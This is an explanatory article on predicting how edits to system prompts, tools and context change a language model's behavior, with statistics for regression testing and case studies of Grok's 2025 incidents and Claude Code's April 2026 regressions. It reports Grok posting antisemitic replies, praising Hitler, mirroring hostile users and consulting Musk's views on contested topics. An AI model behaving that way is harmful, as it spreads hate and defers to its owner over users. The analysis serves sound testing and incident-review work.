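# Forecasting how changes to system prompts, tools and context will alter a language model's behavior

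## What a configuration change is and how a forecast of its effects is scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute how likely each continuation is, and the developer may then leave them unchanged for months. Products such as Claude and ChatGPT combine a model with written instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved documents and settings that the developer has added. Changing these additions requires no training and can take minutes, but it can also alter the assistant's behavior in ways nobody intended, as a length limit did in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in April 2026.

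Developers want to know what an edit will do before it reaches users. This requires a precise definition of an edit's effect and a way to tell a good forecast from a lucky one.

### The parts of a configuration

The configuration is everything a developer sets around a fixed model. Its best-known part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. Microsoft's guide for designers, *System prompt engineering*, builds one from a role, a task, rules and an example of ideal output. The configuration also includes tool definitions, which are short descriptions of functions the model may call, such as a web search, and the arguments each function takes. The developer may also supply documents or notes from earlier conversations. The rest of the configuration consists of reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate working the model produces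 before it answers, and sampling settings, which control how the software picks each piece of output.

When a user sends a message, a layer of software called the harness joins the system prompt, the tool definitions, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text. The model uses that text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. If the output is a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text before the model continues. The model's context is all the text available to it when it produces a response, regardless of the source.

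The weights act as a fixed function, and the configuration is part of the input. Changing one line of the system prompt changes the text from which the model computes every later probability. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can grow into a different answer. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measured changes inside the network by comparing activations, the intermediate numbers in each layer, with and without a given system prompt. It counted a layer as modified when a similarity score fell below 0.95. The share of modified layers had a correlation of 0.761 with the size of the change in behavior.

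*Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, reports an extreme case. One fine-tuned model scored 73% on 11 test cases with its application's usual prompt and 0% on the same cases with a generic prompt. With the generic prompt, the model gave answers outside the five permitted options, so the drop is weak evidence about its judgment, but it would still have affected anyone relying on the output.

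Anthropic publishes dated revisions of the core system prompt for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see ordinary edits. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes versions dated 30 October and 9 November 2026 for the same model. Among other changes, the later version replaces Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the list of current models and no longer mentions AI research in a sentence on that model's extra safeguards. Expecting these edits to have no effect on how Opus 5 answers a medical question, as almost anyone would, is a forecast, and such forecasts about small edits are sometimes wrong. The same prompt has a slot for the current date and time, and Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found in *Dating the Model* that changing only the date in a system prompt moved accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates.

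The published text is also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it is one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. Updates to it do not apply to the Claude API, which other developers use to access the model. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that does not appear in its published prompt. The model described more blocks of instructions, which are added depending on the features turned on in a session. A model's account of its own prompt is not strong evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic has stated.

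### What real system prompts contain

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, merged four public collections of system prompts, gathered in June and July 2026, into a corpus of 407 files from 62 vendors. Excluding near-duplicates, the corpus has 370 unique documents. Anthropic published 31 of the files, and the others are leaks or reconstructions by outsiders. The researchers then used a simple program to sort each paragraph by its function.

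| Function of the text | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal and intellectual property | 2.1% |
| Defense against injected instructions | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

These shares are rough because the program labels text by its vocabulary, and in a check on 48 paragraphs it chose the right label for 35. But the emphatic rules show a similar pattern. Of 4,725 lines with words such as NEVER or CRITICAL, 639 concerned tool protocol and 56 concerned harmful content. Patsakis and colleagues add that a single sentence can have a decisive effect on policy, so word counts don't measure importance. Still, a team that tests only its edits to safety wording will leave most of the prompt untested.

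Prompts for chat assistants average 5,630 words and those for coding agents 3,878, though lengths vary greatly in both groups. The corpus has both an official and a leaked prompt for each of five Claude models. The leaked versions are on average 6.6 times as long, at 20,215 words against 3,080. Safety policy takes up about a third of the official versions and 9% of the leaked ones, where tool instructions dominate.

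System prompts change often. Anthropic's official archive, which runs from July 2024 to May 2026, has 12 dated prompts for its Sonnet models. From one to the next, Anthropic added or removed a total of 1,319 words on average, for a net growth of 362. For the nine Opus prompts, the averages were 1,424 words of turnover and 585 of growth. The turnover figures count a replaced word twice, as a removal and an addition, and some revisions accompanied a new model. Even so, this is heavy rewriting for texts of about 3,000 words. A sequence of leaked Claude prompts shows more than ten times that turnover, which Patsakis and colleagues attribute to the instability of the leaks rather than to real edits.

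That gap is a reason for caution about what leaked prompts represent. They show what kinds of text developers write, but they cannot establish what a particular product runs today or what its vendor's policy is, and 341 of the 407 files have no duplicate in another collection to check them against. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts from similar collections, points out that products whose prompts are easy to extract are probably over-represented. The corpus also contains only text, and Patsakis and colleagues leave open whether the differences between prompts change what deployed models do.

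### Behavior rates, effects and noise

To put a number on such a change, call the configuration before an edit C and the one after it C′. Fix a behavior, for instance stating a child's medicine dose without asking the child's age or weight. Fix also a distribution of inputs, such as the conversations users hold with the assistant in an ordinary week. The behavior rate r(C) is the probability that the response to an input from that distribution shows the behavior. The effect of the edit is the difference

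Δ = r(C′) − r(C),

with the same distribution of inputs in both terms. If the users change at the same time as the prompt, a comparison of the rates before and after release mixes the two causes.

A developer estimates r by running the configuration on n inputs and having a grader (often another language model) mark the k responses that show the behavior. The estimate is k/n. For example, if 8 of 400 conversations show the behavior before the edit and 14 of the same 400 show it afterwards, the estimated rates are 2.0% and 3.5%, and the estimated effect is +1.5 percentage points.

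An apparent effect of a configuration change may be chance variation, because the same configuration gives different outputs on different runs. The software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the likeliest token, should remove this randomness but often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They differed because the number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. When the calculations were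 rewritten to avoid this, all 1,000 texts were identical.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for judging such differences. The standard error of a rate p measured on n independent inputs is √(p(1−p)/n). The standard error of a difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In the example, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −0.8 to +3.8 points, so the edit may have changed nothing. Ten times as many conversations with the same rates would narrow the interval to between +0.8 and +2.2 points.

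Running both configurations on the same inputs also reduces the noise, because inputs that provoke the behavior under one tend to provoke it under the other, and that shared variation cancels out of the difference. If the paired scores correlate at 0.5, the interval for 400 conversations shrinks to between −0.1 and +3.1. Sampling each input several times reduces the noise from the model's random draws, but not the noise from which inputs happened to be in the sample.

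Related inputs carry less information than the same number of independent ones. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a direct safeguard, a null test that compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between those samples is noise, and the effect of a real edit has to exceed it.

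### Four routes to an estimate

A developer can estimate Δ by running the new configuration on a sample of inputs, extrapolating from partial changes, asking the model, or training a predictor.

The most direct way to forecast the effects of a configuration change is to run the changed configuration on sample conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how engineers at Nubank, a digital bank, put changed customer-service agents through batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. This caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setting before they reached customers. But the simulations used stand-ins for every tool that alters records, so they didn't test how the real back end behaves. Batches of 100 are also too small to catch rare behaviors reliably. A behavior that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will be absent from about nine batches in ten. Replaying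 real conversations, as OpenAI has done with new models, brings the sample closer to actual use. With either method, predicting behavior in deployment still means extrapolating from the sample to other users, live tools and longer exchanges.

The other methods try to avoid that run or replace it. One is to remove or alter one segment of a prompt at a time, record what each change does, and combine the results to estimate the effect of an edit nobody has run. Readings of the model's activations may serve a similar purpose. Combining results this way works to the extent that segments act independently, which there is reason to doubt. In the corpus of Patsakis and colleagues, 286 of 407 files contain both instructions to be brief and instructions to be thorough. The effect of deleting one such instruction plausibly depends on whether the other is present.

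Asking a model how it would behave takes almost no effort, but the answers can be very poor forecasts. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this method on nine behavioral evaluations. When models were given a description of the situation, their forecasts of their own rates were almost uncorrelated with the measured rates (+0.04).

To train a predictor, researchers measure the effects of many edits and fit a model to the results, so that it can forecast the effects of edits outside the training set. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this with prompt edits in *Would this change your answer?*, but they concede that anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead. A predictor is useful when runs are expensive, when there are too many candidate edits to test, or when the situation of interest is hard to set up.

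### Scoring a forecast against no change

Researchers score these forecasts in several ways, and a forecast can look excellent on one and poor on another.

Correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the forecasts rise and fall with the measured values. Forecasts that are all ten times too high can still reach 1. Measurement noise keeps even a perfect forecaster below 1, so Blandfort and Pawar also compute the highest correlation that the noise in each test allows. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case, such as an edit that changed the behavior, above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Like correlation, AUROC does not measure whether the predicted values are the right size.

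The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened, and lower is better. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses it as a training reward, with the measured behavior rate as the target. Errors about rare behaviors barely affect the score. A forecast of 0.1% when the true rate is 1% has a squared error of only 0.000081. Multiplicative error is large for such misses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, define it as the larger of forecast/realized and realized/forecast, which is 10 in this example. Since a zero count would make the ratio infinite, they add half an event to each count and one to each sample size.

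These scores mean little unless they are compared with the score of a forecast that nothing will change (Δ = 0). If an edit barely changes most behaviors, that forecast will be nearly right about most of them, even though it uses no information about the edit. Correlation across many behaviors especially overstates a forecaster's skill, because common behaviors tend to stay common and rare ones rare, so the rates before the edit will correlate strongly with the rates after it.

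If the true rate after the edit in the example is 3.5%, the no-change forecast of 2.0% has a multiplicative error of 1.75. A forecast of 7% correctly predicts an increase but has an error of 2, so it scores worse than the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast can be hard to beat on average error, but it can't help decide which edit to hold back, because it gives every edit the same score and so has an AUROC of 0.5 for picking out the edits that matter.

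Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for a new model. Their forecasts were more accurate than using the previous model's rates as the prediction in only 11 of the 20 categories, and no more accurate on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in a partly different set of 11 categories, and the forecasts had the smaller multiplicative error in 8 of these. Safety decisions depend on the categories with large changes, but nobody could have listed them before release.

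## Three instruction lines in Grok, July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began behaving very differently after an unintended edit. Users of X, the social network xAI owned, could tag @grok in a post, and Grok would reply publicly in the same thread. xAI later named three lines of instructions that it held responsible, so we can ask what someone could have predicted by reading or testing those lines beforehand.

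### Sixteen hours on July 7 and 8

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated the software that prepares input for the bot's language model. By xAI's account, the update unexpectedly added a block of old instructions that the company no longer intended to use. The language model itself did not change.

xAI's staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8. That day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In Turkey, a court ordered restrictions on access to Grok's content after allegations that it had insulted President Erdoğan and his late mother, eWeek reported. xAI turned the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update, citing a rise in abusive use. It published an apology and an explanation on July 12.

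The old block had eleven instructions, and several look harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt and checking what changed. It blamed three lines:

- an instruction to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- an instruction to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the reply;
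- an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

In the part of the statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI said these lines together led Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already triggered in a thread, including hate speech, and sometimes to ignore its core values to make a reply more engaging. xAI said the tone instruction in particular also led Grok to prioritize matching the earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

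xAI gave no numbers. It did not report how often each version of the prompt produced hateful replies, or whether any of the three lines would have done harm without the others. Removing one line at a time can show that a behavior needs that line, but not what the line would do by itself.

### Why reading the prompt was not enough

A reviewer could guess from the line about offending people that Grok would become ruder. The tone instruction is much harder to judge, because its effect depends on what someone else has written. It should produce a cheerful reply under a birthday post, but it may produce another antisemitic joke in a thread of antisemitic jokes. The same instruction would look sensible in a customer-service bot's prompt.

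Suppose that posts fall into groups, and that group g makes up a share w_g of all posts. If an edit changes the behavior rate within that group by Δ_g, its overall effect is

Δ = Σ w_g Δ_g.

For a tone instruction, Δ_g could be close to zero for nearly every group but large for hostile threads. *Asking Grok* (2026) analyzed 169,137 pairs of user prompts and Grok replies on X. Fact-checking and requests for context accounted for 54.4% of the prompts, and harassment for 0.4%. If the old instructions raised the rate of hateful replies from 0 to 25% on that 0.4% (an invented figure) and changed nothing else, the overall rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hateful reply, a tester would then need about 3,000 random posts, or eleven from the hostile group.

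xAI said that before a release, its staff first evaluate the new language model by itself, then connect it to the @grok software and test the whole system, including by red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behavior). It said this included testing the bot's prompt and tools "against the distribution of personas on X". If that meant a representative sample of users, the tests would have included few threads of the kind that led to the bad behavior.

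xAI did not say whether the July 7 update went through these tests. If xAI treated the update as an ordinary code change, the quality of the prompt tests hardly mattered. Comparing the full text sent to the model before and after the update would have been much less work and would have caught the accident, because eleven unexpected lines would have stood out without anyone running the model.

Testing the edit on a good sample of earlier traffic would still have understated the damage, because the inputs changed in response to the edit. Grok's replies were public, and xAI reported that abusive use grew during the day. Each hateful reply also became part of the context for the next one in its thread, and a test that sends Grok one post at a time would miss that escalation.

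### Evidence from outside xAI

Part of xAI's account fits the public record. One line in the old block called Grok "extremely skeptical", a phrase that also appeared in the prompts xAI published in May, as *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported at the time. This supports the claim that the block was old. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. That line may predate the archive, or xAI, which was updating the archive by hand, may have used it without publishing it.

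Another edit makes the cause harder to isolate. On the morning of July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI had just changed the published prompt on purpose. The new text instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were substantiated. Users were already complaining that Grok had shifted to the right. Lawler confirmed in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* that these lines were separate from the ones xAI blamed.

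*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) lists dated edits showing that xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on July 9 and added a similar permission on July 12. So the deliberate edit and the accidental one were both in force during the incident. xAI's ablations may have ruled out the deliberate edit as a cause, but its explanation covers only the accidental one.

The tone instruction also doesn't fully explain Grok's behavior if Engadget is right that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. On July 9, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". His remark and xAI's statement both attribute much of the behavior to what users wrote, an explanation that fits unprompted references less well.

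The best independent data on Grok's replies are of little use for studying July 8 itself. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic and labeled none of them an identity attack. The researchers warn that X may have removed the worst posts before collection. They also sampled only about 150 threads per six hours in July, or roughly 400 for the whole incident.

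Their data still support the mechanism. Annotators read the 366 flagged replies and found that most followed a user's request to play a character or mirrored a user's hostile tone. One user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and Grok gave a factual explanation full of profanity. Since the data cover seven months, Grok probably mirrored hostile users even without the old instructions, and the tone line strengthened an existing tendency. The tendency had limits. When a user asked how a cartoon queen would handle "jewish subversion", Grok answered playfully about the cartoon but rejected the phrase as conspiracy talk.

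### An unreviewed edit and an unforeseen inference

Two months before the July incident, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to the statement quoted by VentureBeat. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

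xAI never released the exact wording. But by its own description the instruction was about the topic that Grok then kept raising, so a reviewer would have had a good idea of what it would do. The failure was one of change control, because the edit reached users without anyone having to approve it. A similar case had occurred in February, when users found that Grok 3's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, as VentureBeat reported. An xAI cofounder said an employee had pushed that change without asking for confirmation. Neumann and colleagues attribute the July incident to "unauthorized changes" too, but that was xAI's explanation for May.

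Grok 4, a new model, had a different problem in the same month as the Hitler posts. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position in its reasoning. Several users reproduced this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The prompt called for sources representing all sides on contentious topics, and nothing in it instructed Grok to consult Musk.

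xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. With "Who should one" support in place of "Who do you", Grok gave a longer answer based on a range of sources. A question about the best type of mango led to no search for Musk.

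On July 15 xAI added a line requiring responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI had already said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, which suggests that it regarded the prompt edit as a stopgap.

A second edit addressed an after-effect of the July 8 incident. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts and gave that as its name. xAI instructed it to avoid such searches for questions about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the first wording didn't cover every case. In the deployed prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), xAI also instructs Grok to reject any of its own earlier vulgar posts that appear in search results.

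### Test inputs that would have caught each failure

After the May edit, Grok inserted the topic into replies about almost anything, so a few dozen ordinary questions would have revealed the problem. Better forecasting would not have helped, though, because the person who made the edit bypassed the step where anyone would have looked at a forecast.

For the July 7 update, testers would have needed to run hostile threads several posts long through the production software, using the text it sent to the model. Testing only the approved prompt would have missed the old instructions. xAI later built a test of this kind, which simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies and checked that the problem was gone. Such a regression test guards against a repeat of the same failure. To catch the first one, somebody at xAI would have had to think of including extremist threads in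 the test set, which doesn't seem far-fetched for a bot that replies to strangers on X.

Grok 4's searches for Musk would have been hard to predict but easy to observe with the right test. Testers needed to turn on live search and ask short questions about contested subjects, addressed to "you". Neutral, impersonal questions would have missed the behavior. The grader also had to inspect the search queries, because a one-word answer doesn't show where it came from. Nobody could have found the exact surname problem before July 8, because the posts that Grok later retrieved did not exist yet. But testers could have planted false claims about Grok in its search results to see whether it would repeat them.

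### What xAI has published since

xAI kept publishing prompts after the incident. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that the company regularly released the full text for its Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their frontier systems. *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, a news report from January 2026, found Grok's safety instructions still on GitHub, last updated two months earlier.

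There is less evidence from later dates. SourcePulse's directory entry *grok-prompts* still listed the collection in May 2026, but this does not show that the files match what xAI runs. In July 2026, xAI released the code of its programming tool Grok Build, including the main system prompt, as Willison reported in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. Yet Patsakis and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no vendor in their corpus except Anthropic publishes a comparable dated archive.

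The company has disclosed much less about how it reviews changes. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. The risk framework that xAI (2025) issued six weeks after the incident lists system prompts among its safeguards and presents public use of Grok on X as a way to spot risks quickly, but it describes no procedure for approving prompt edits. Praise for Hitler would not obviously have breached either of the framework's numerical limits: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and its rate of dishonesty on a test must stay below 1 in 2.

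The xAI (2026) framework, which took effect on June 30, 2026, lists what may trigger a new evaluation: an updated model, a serious incident, a use or integration that materially increases risk, or reason to believe that the basis for accepting a risk has changed. An edit to a system prompt could fall under the last two, but the framework does not list prompt edits as a trigger. It also lets xAI decide whether to carry out a post-mortem after an incident.

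## A length limit in Claude Code, April 2026, and the practice of regression testing

xAI reactivated its old Grok instructions by accident. In the same kind of trouble nine months later, Anthropic had written the harmful instruction on purpose and tested it for weeks. Users of its coding tool, Claude Code, had been complaining since early March 2026 that the tool's work had got worse. Anthropic, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its postmortem of April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model.

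### Four days under a word limit

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16. It tended to write more than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. This helped it on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic tried several remedies, including a new line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

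As worded, the exception covers only final responses. A coding agent repeatedly reads a file, notes what it found, makes an edit, runs the tests and reads the result. The 25-word limit applied to the notes it wrote between these steps. Anthropic did not explain why the line did harm, but shorter notes may have left the model with less information to use at the next step.

Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations it had chosen, and released the line with Opus 4.7. While investigating the complaints, its engineers ran ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

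The 3% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give its number of tasks, or say whether it meant three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. The number of evaluations in the broader set also matters. If there were 20 independent ones and the line was harmless, the chance that at least one would show a statistically significant fall is about 40%. Both models' scores fell, which makes a fluke less likely, although the two presumably attempted the same tasks. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the line "in combination with other prompt changes", so a test of the line in an older prompt could have missed the harm.

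I think most engineers would agree that the direction of the effect was predictable. Anthropic already believed that the extra words helped Opus 4.7 on hard problems, so hard problems were the place to look for damage. The size of the effect was much harder to predict. The original evaluations either lacked the kind of task on which performance fell or contained too few such tasks for the drop to stand out. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls the evaluation suite too narrow, which fits Anthropic's account, but Anthropic did not publish enough to show whether the suite needed new kinds of task or just more tasks.

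### Lower effort and lost reasoning

The first of the three changes was to reasoning effort. Anthropic had set the default to high when it added Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, and some users found that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On most tasks in internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4. Users then began reporting that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and it restored the high default on April 7.

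So the tests had correctly predicted a loss of quality, and Anthropic then misjudged how much users would mind. No coding benchmark measures that.

On March 26 Anthropic changed which parts of a conversation Claude Code sends to the model. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the history, so on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of recent text, called a cache, and discard it after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the servers had to process the whole conversation again anyway, so Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once at that point to leave less text to process.

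A bug made Claude Code clear the reasoning on every later turn as well, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the bug cleared even the current turn's reasoning. Claude continued with less and less record of what it had been trying to do, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The shortened requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits early.

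The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that starts a fresh session would miss it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

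Anthropic called these stale sessions, which had sat idle for an hour, a corner case. Willison (2026) reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 of them open, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recent ones. Both could be right, since stale sessions might be a small share of all sessions and still account for much of the work that heavy users do.

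### Why the changes were hard to tell apart

| Change | In force | Models | Where it had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions on the default setting |
| Earlier reasoning discarded every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions once idle for over an hour |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Sessions with the new prompt |

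The lower effort and the reasoning bug overlapped for twelve days. The word limits arrived six days after Anthropic had fixed the bug, so the three changes were never all active at once. To people outside Anthropic, though, the period looked like one long decline with confusing interruptions.

To an engineer watching daily user ratings, restoring high effort on April 7 would have appeared to work only partly. It would have helped people who had kept the default, but anyone returning to a stale session would still have had a bad time until April 10. Then the word limits went out on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a fall in ratings could have come from the new model. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 offered a cleaner comparison because their model had not changed. The word limits affected them only because Anthropic had applied an instruction meant for Opus 4.7 to other models too.

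Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Stella Laurenzo, who had less information as an outsider, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. It found that Claude had shifted from researching code first to editing it first. InfoQ notes that these symptoms match the causes Anthropic identified. But a record of ordinary use can't show which change caused which symptom, because the tasks and the user's habits may also have shifted over the same weeks.

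### Writing the tests before the edit

Regression testing means running a fixed set of cases before and after a change to see whether anything got worse. Software engineers did this long before language models existed, and in ordinary code a single failed case usually reveals a fault. When researchers first applied the method to language models, they mainly tested changes of model. *ReCatcher* (2025), for example, found that GPT-4o handled missing imports in Python code worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo. An edit to a prompt can be tested the same way, with the model held fixed.

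The first step is to write down what the edit should change and what should stay the same. For the word limits, testers might write that the median length of text between tool calls should fall below 25 words, and that the share of coding tasks solved should fall by no more than one percentage point. Without the second condition, they would have no agreed definition of failure.

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, recommends collecting test cases before writing any prompt. In advice that Willison (2024) reproduced, she calls test-driven development the "boring yet crucial secret behind good system prompts". The developer gathers messages that the model handles wrongly by default and finds a system prompt that corrects its behavior. Next, the developer looks for messages to which the model misapplies the new prompt, and fixes the prompt. The developer then expands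 the test set and repeats the cycle.

Testers guard against side effects by looking for cases where an instruction would be misapplied, which takes some imagination. For a 25-word limit, they might look for tasks where the model needs more than 25 words between steps, such as tracing a fault through several files while keeping track of which explanations it has ruled out. A suite of short, self-contained exercises would contain few such tasks.

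Test cases for behavior that should stay the same can be reused across edits. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of high-value cases, from core workflows and previously observed failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, a prompt template or the supplied documents change. The comparison checks for breaches such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, since the exact wording will differ anyway. When a developer adds a block of instructions to a prompt built from several blocks, *Instruction Bleed* (2026) advises also rerunning the tests for all the existing blocks, which none of the systems it surveyed did.

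### Running both versions and comparing by subgroup

Because outputs vary, one run per case is weak evidence. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes that a test of an agent should return pass, fail or inconclusive. A regression is a drop in success rate of more than a chosen amount δ. If there are too few runs to decide, the developer reports the result as inconclusive and runs more.

Bhardwaj estimates that it takes about 100 runs per scenario to detect a 10-percentage-point fall in an agent's success rate. With 50 scenarios and complex runs at $5 to $15 each, checking one edit would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Even 100 runs may be too few. By the usual formula, they are enough if the agent succeeded about 87% of the time before the edit and the tester knows that rate exactly. If both versions' rates have to be measured, telling 70% from 60% takes about 385 runs of each version at the same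 statistical error rates.

Testers can spend less by using sequential testing, which means checking the evidence as results come in and stopping once it is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments this cut the number of runs by 78%. Another way to save money is to record more about each run than whether it succeeded, such as which tools the agent used and how many steps it took. Bhardwaj's summary of these features detected 86% of behavioral changes in a setting where pass-or-fail scores detected none. The experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each, so the scenarios were far simpler than the expensive ones in his estimate. A change in tool use is only a reason to look closer, since the agent may be working differently but just as well.

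An average over all cases can hide a group that got worse. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) tested two edits that developers had made to the prompts of mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source coding agent. They ran the old and new versions with the same model on 500 software issues from 12 Python projects.

The first edit, which seemed minor, renamed the command for submitting finished work, told the agent to submit only when all its work was complete, and stated that it could not continue afterwards. The share of issues solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. The second edit replaced a strict text format for commands with ordinary tool calls, and the share rose from 37.8% to 62.4%. But when Muse and colleagues divided the issues into 60 groups, the agent did worse on 12 of them after the second edit.

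Those 12 may partly reflect chance. At least half the groups contained only five issues, and one extra failure was enough to count a group as worse. Muse and colleagues also formed the groups partly by how the old version had performed, so most were nearly all successes or nearly all failures. A group with only successes can't improve, and some of these groups would probably have done worse if the researchers had just rerun the old version. A tester can avoid this by defining the groups before seeing any results, or can run a null test to see how many groups get worse by chance.

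### How many tasks it takes to see a three-point fall

Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of tasks, and an edit lowers this to 67%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the old and new versions run on separate samples of independent tasks, each sample needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

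tasks. The two constants come from the normal distribution, 1.96 for the false-alarm rate and 0.84 for the power. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.67, the result is about 3,760 tasks per version. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many.

Running both versions on the same tasks helps a great deal. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, contribute nothing to the difference, so what matters is the share d of tasks on which the outcomes differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the formula for the smallest difference that a paired test can detect with 80% power. Solved for the number of tasks, it becomes

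n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)².

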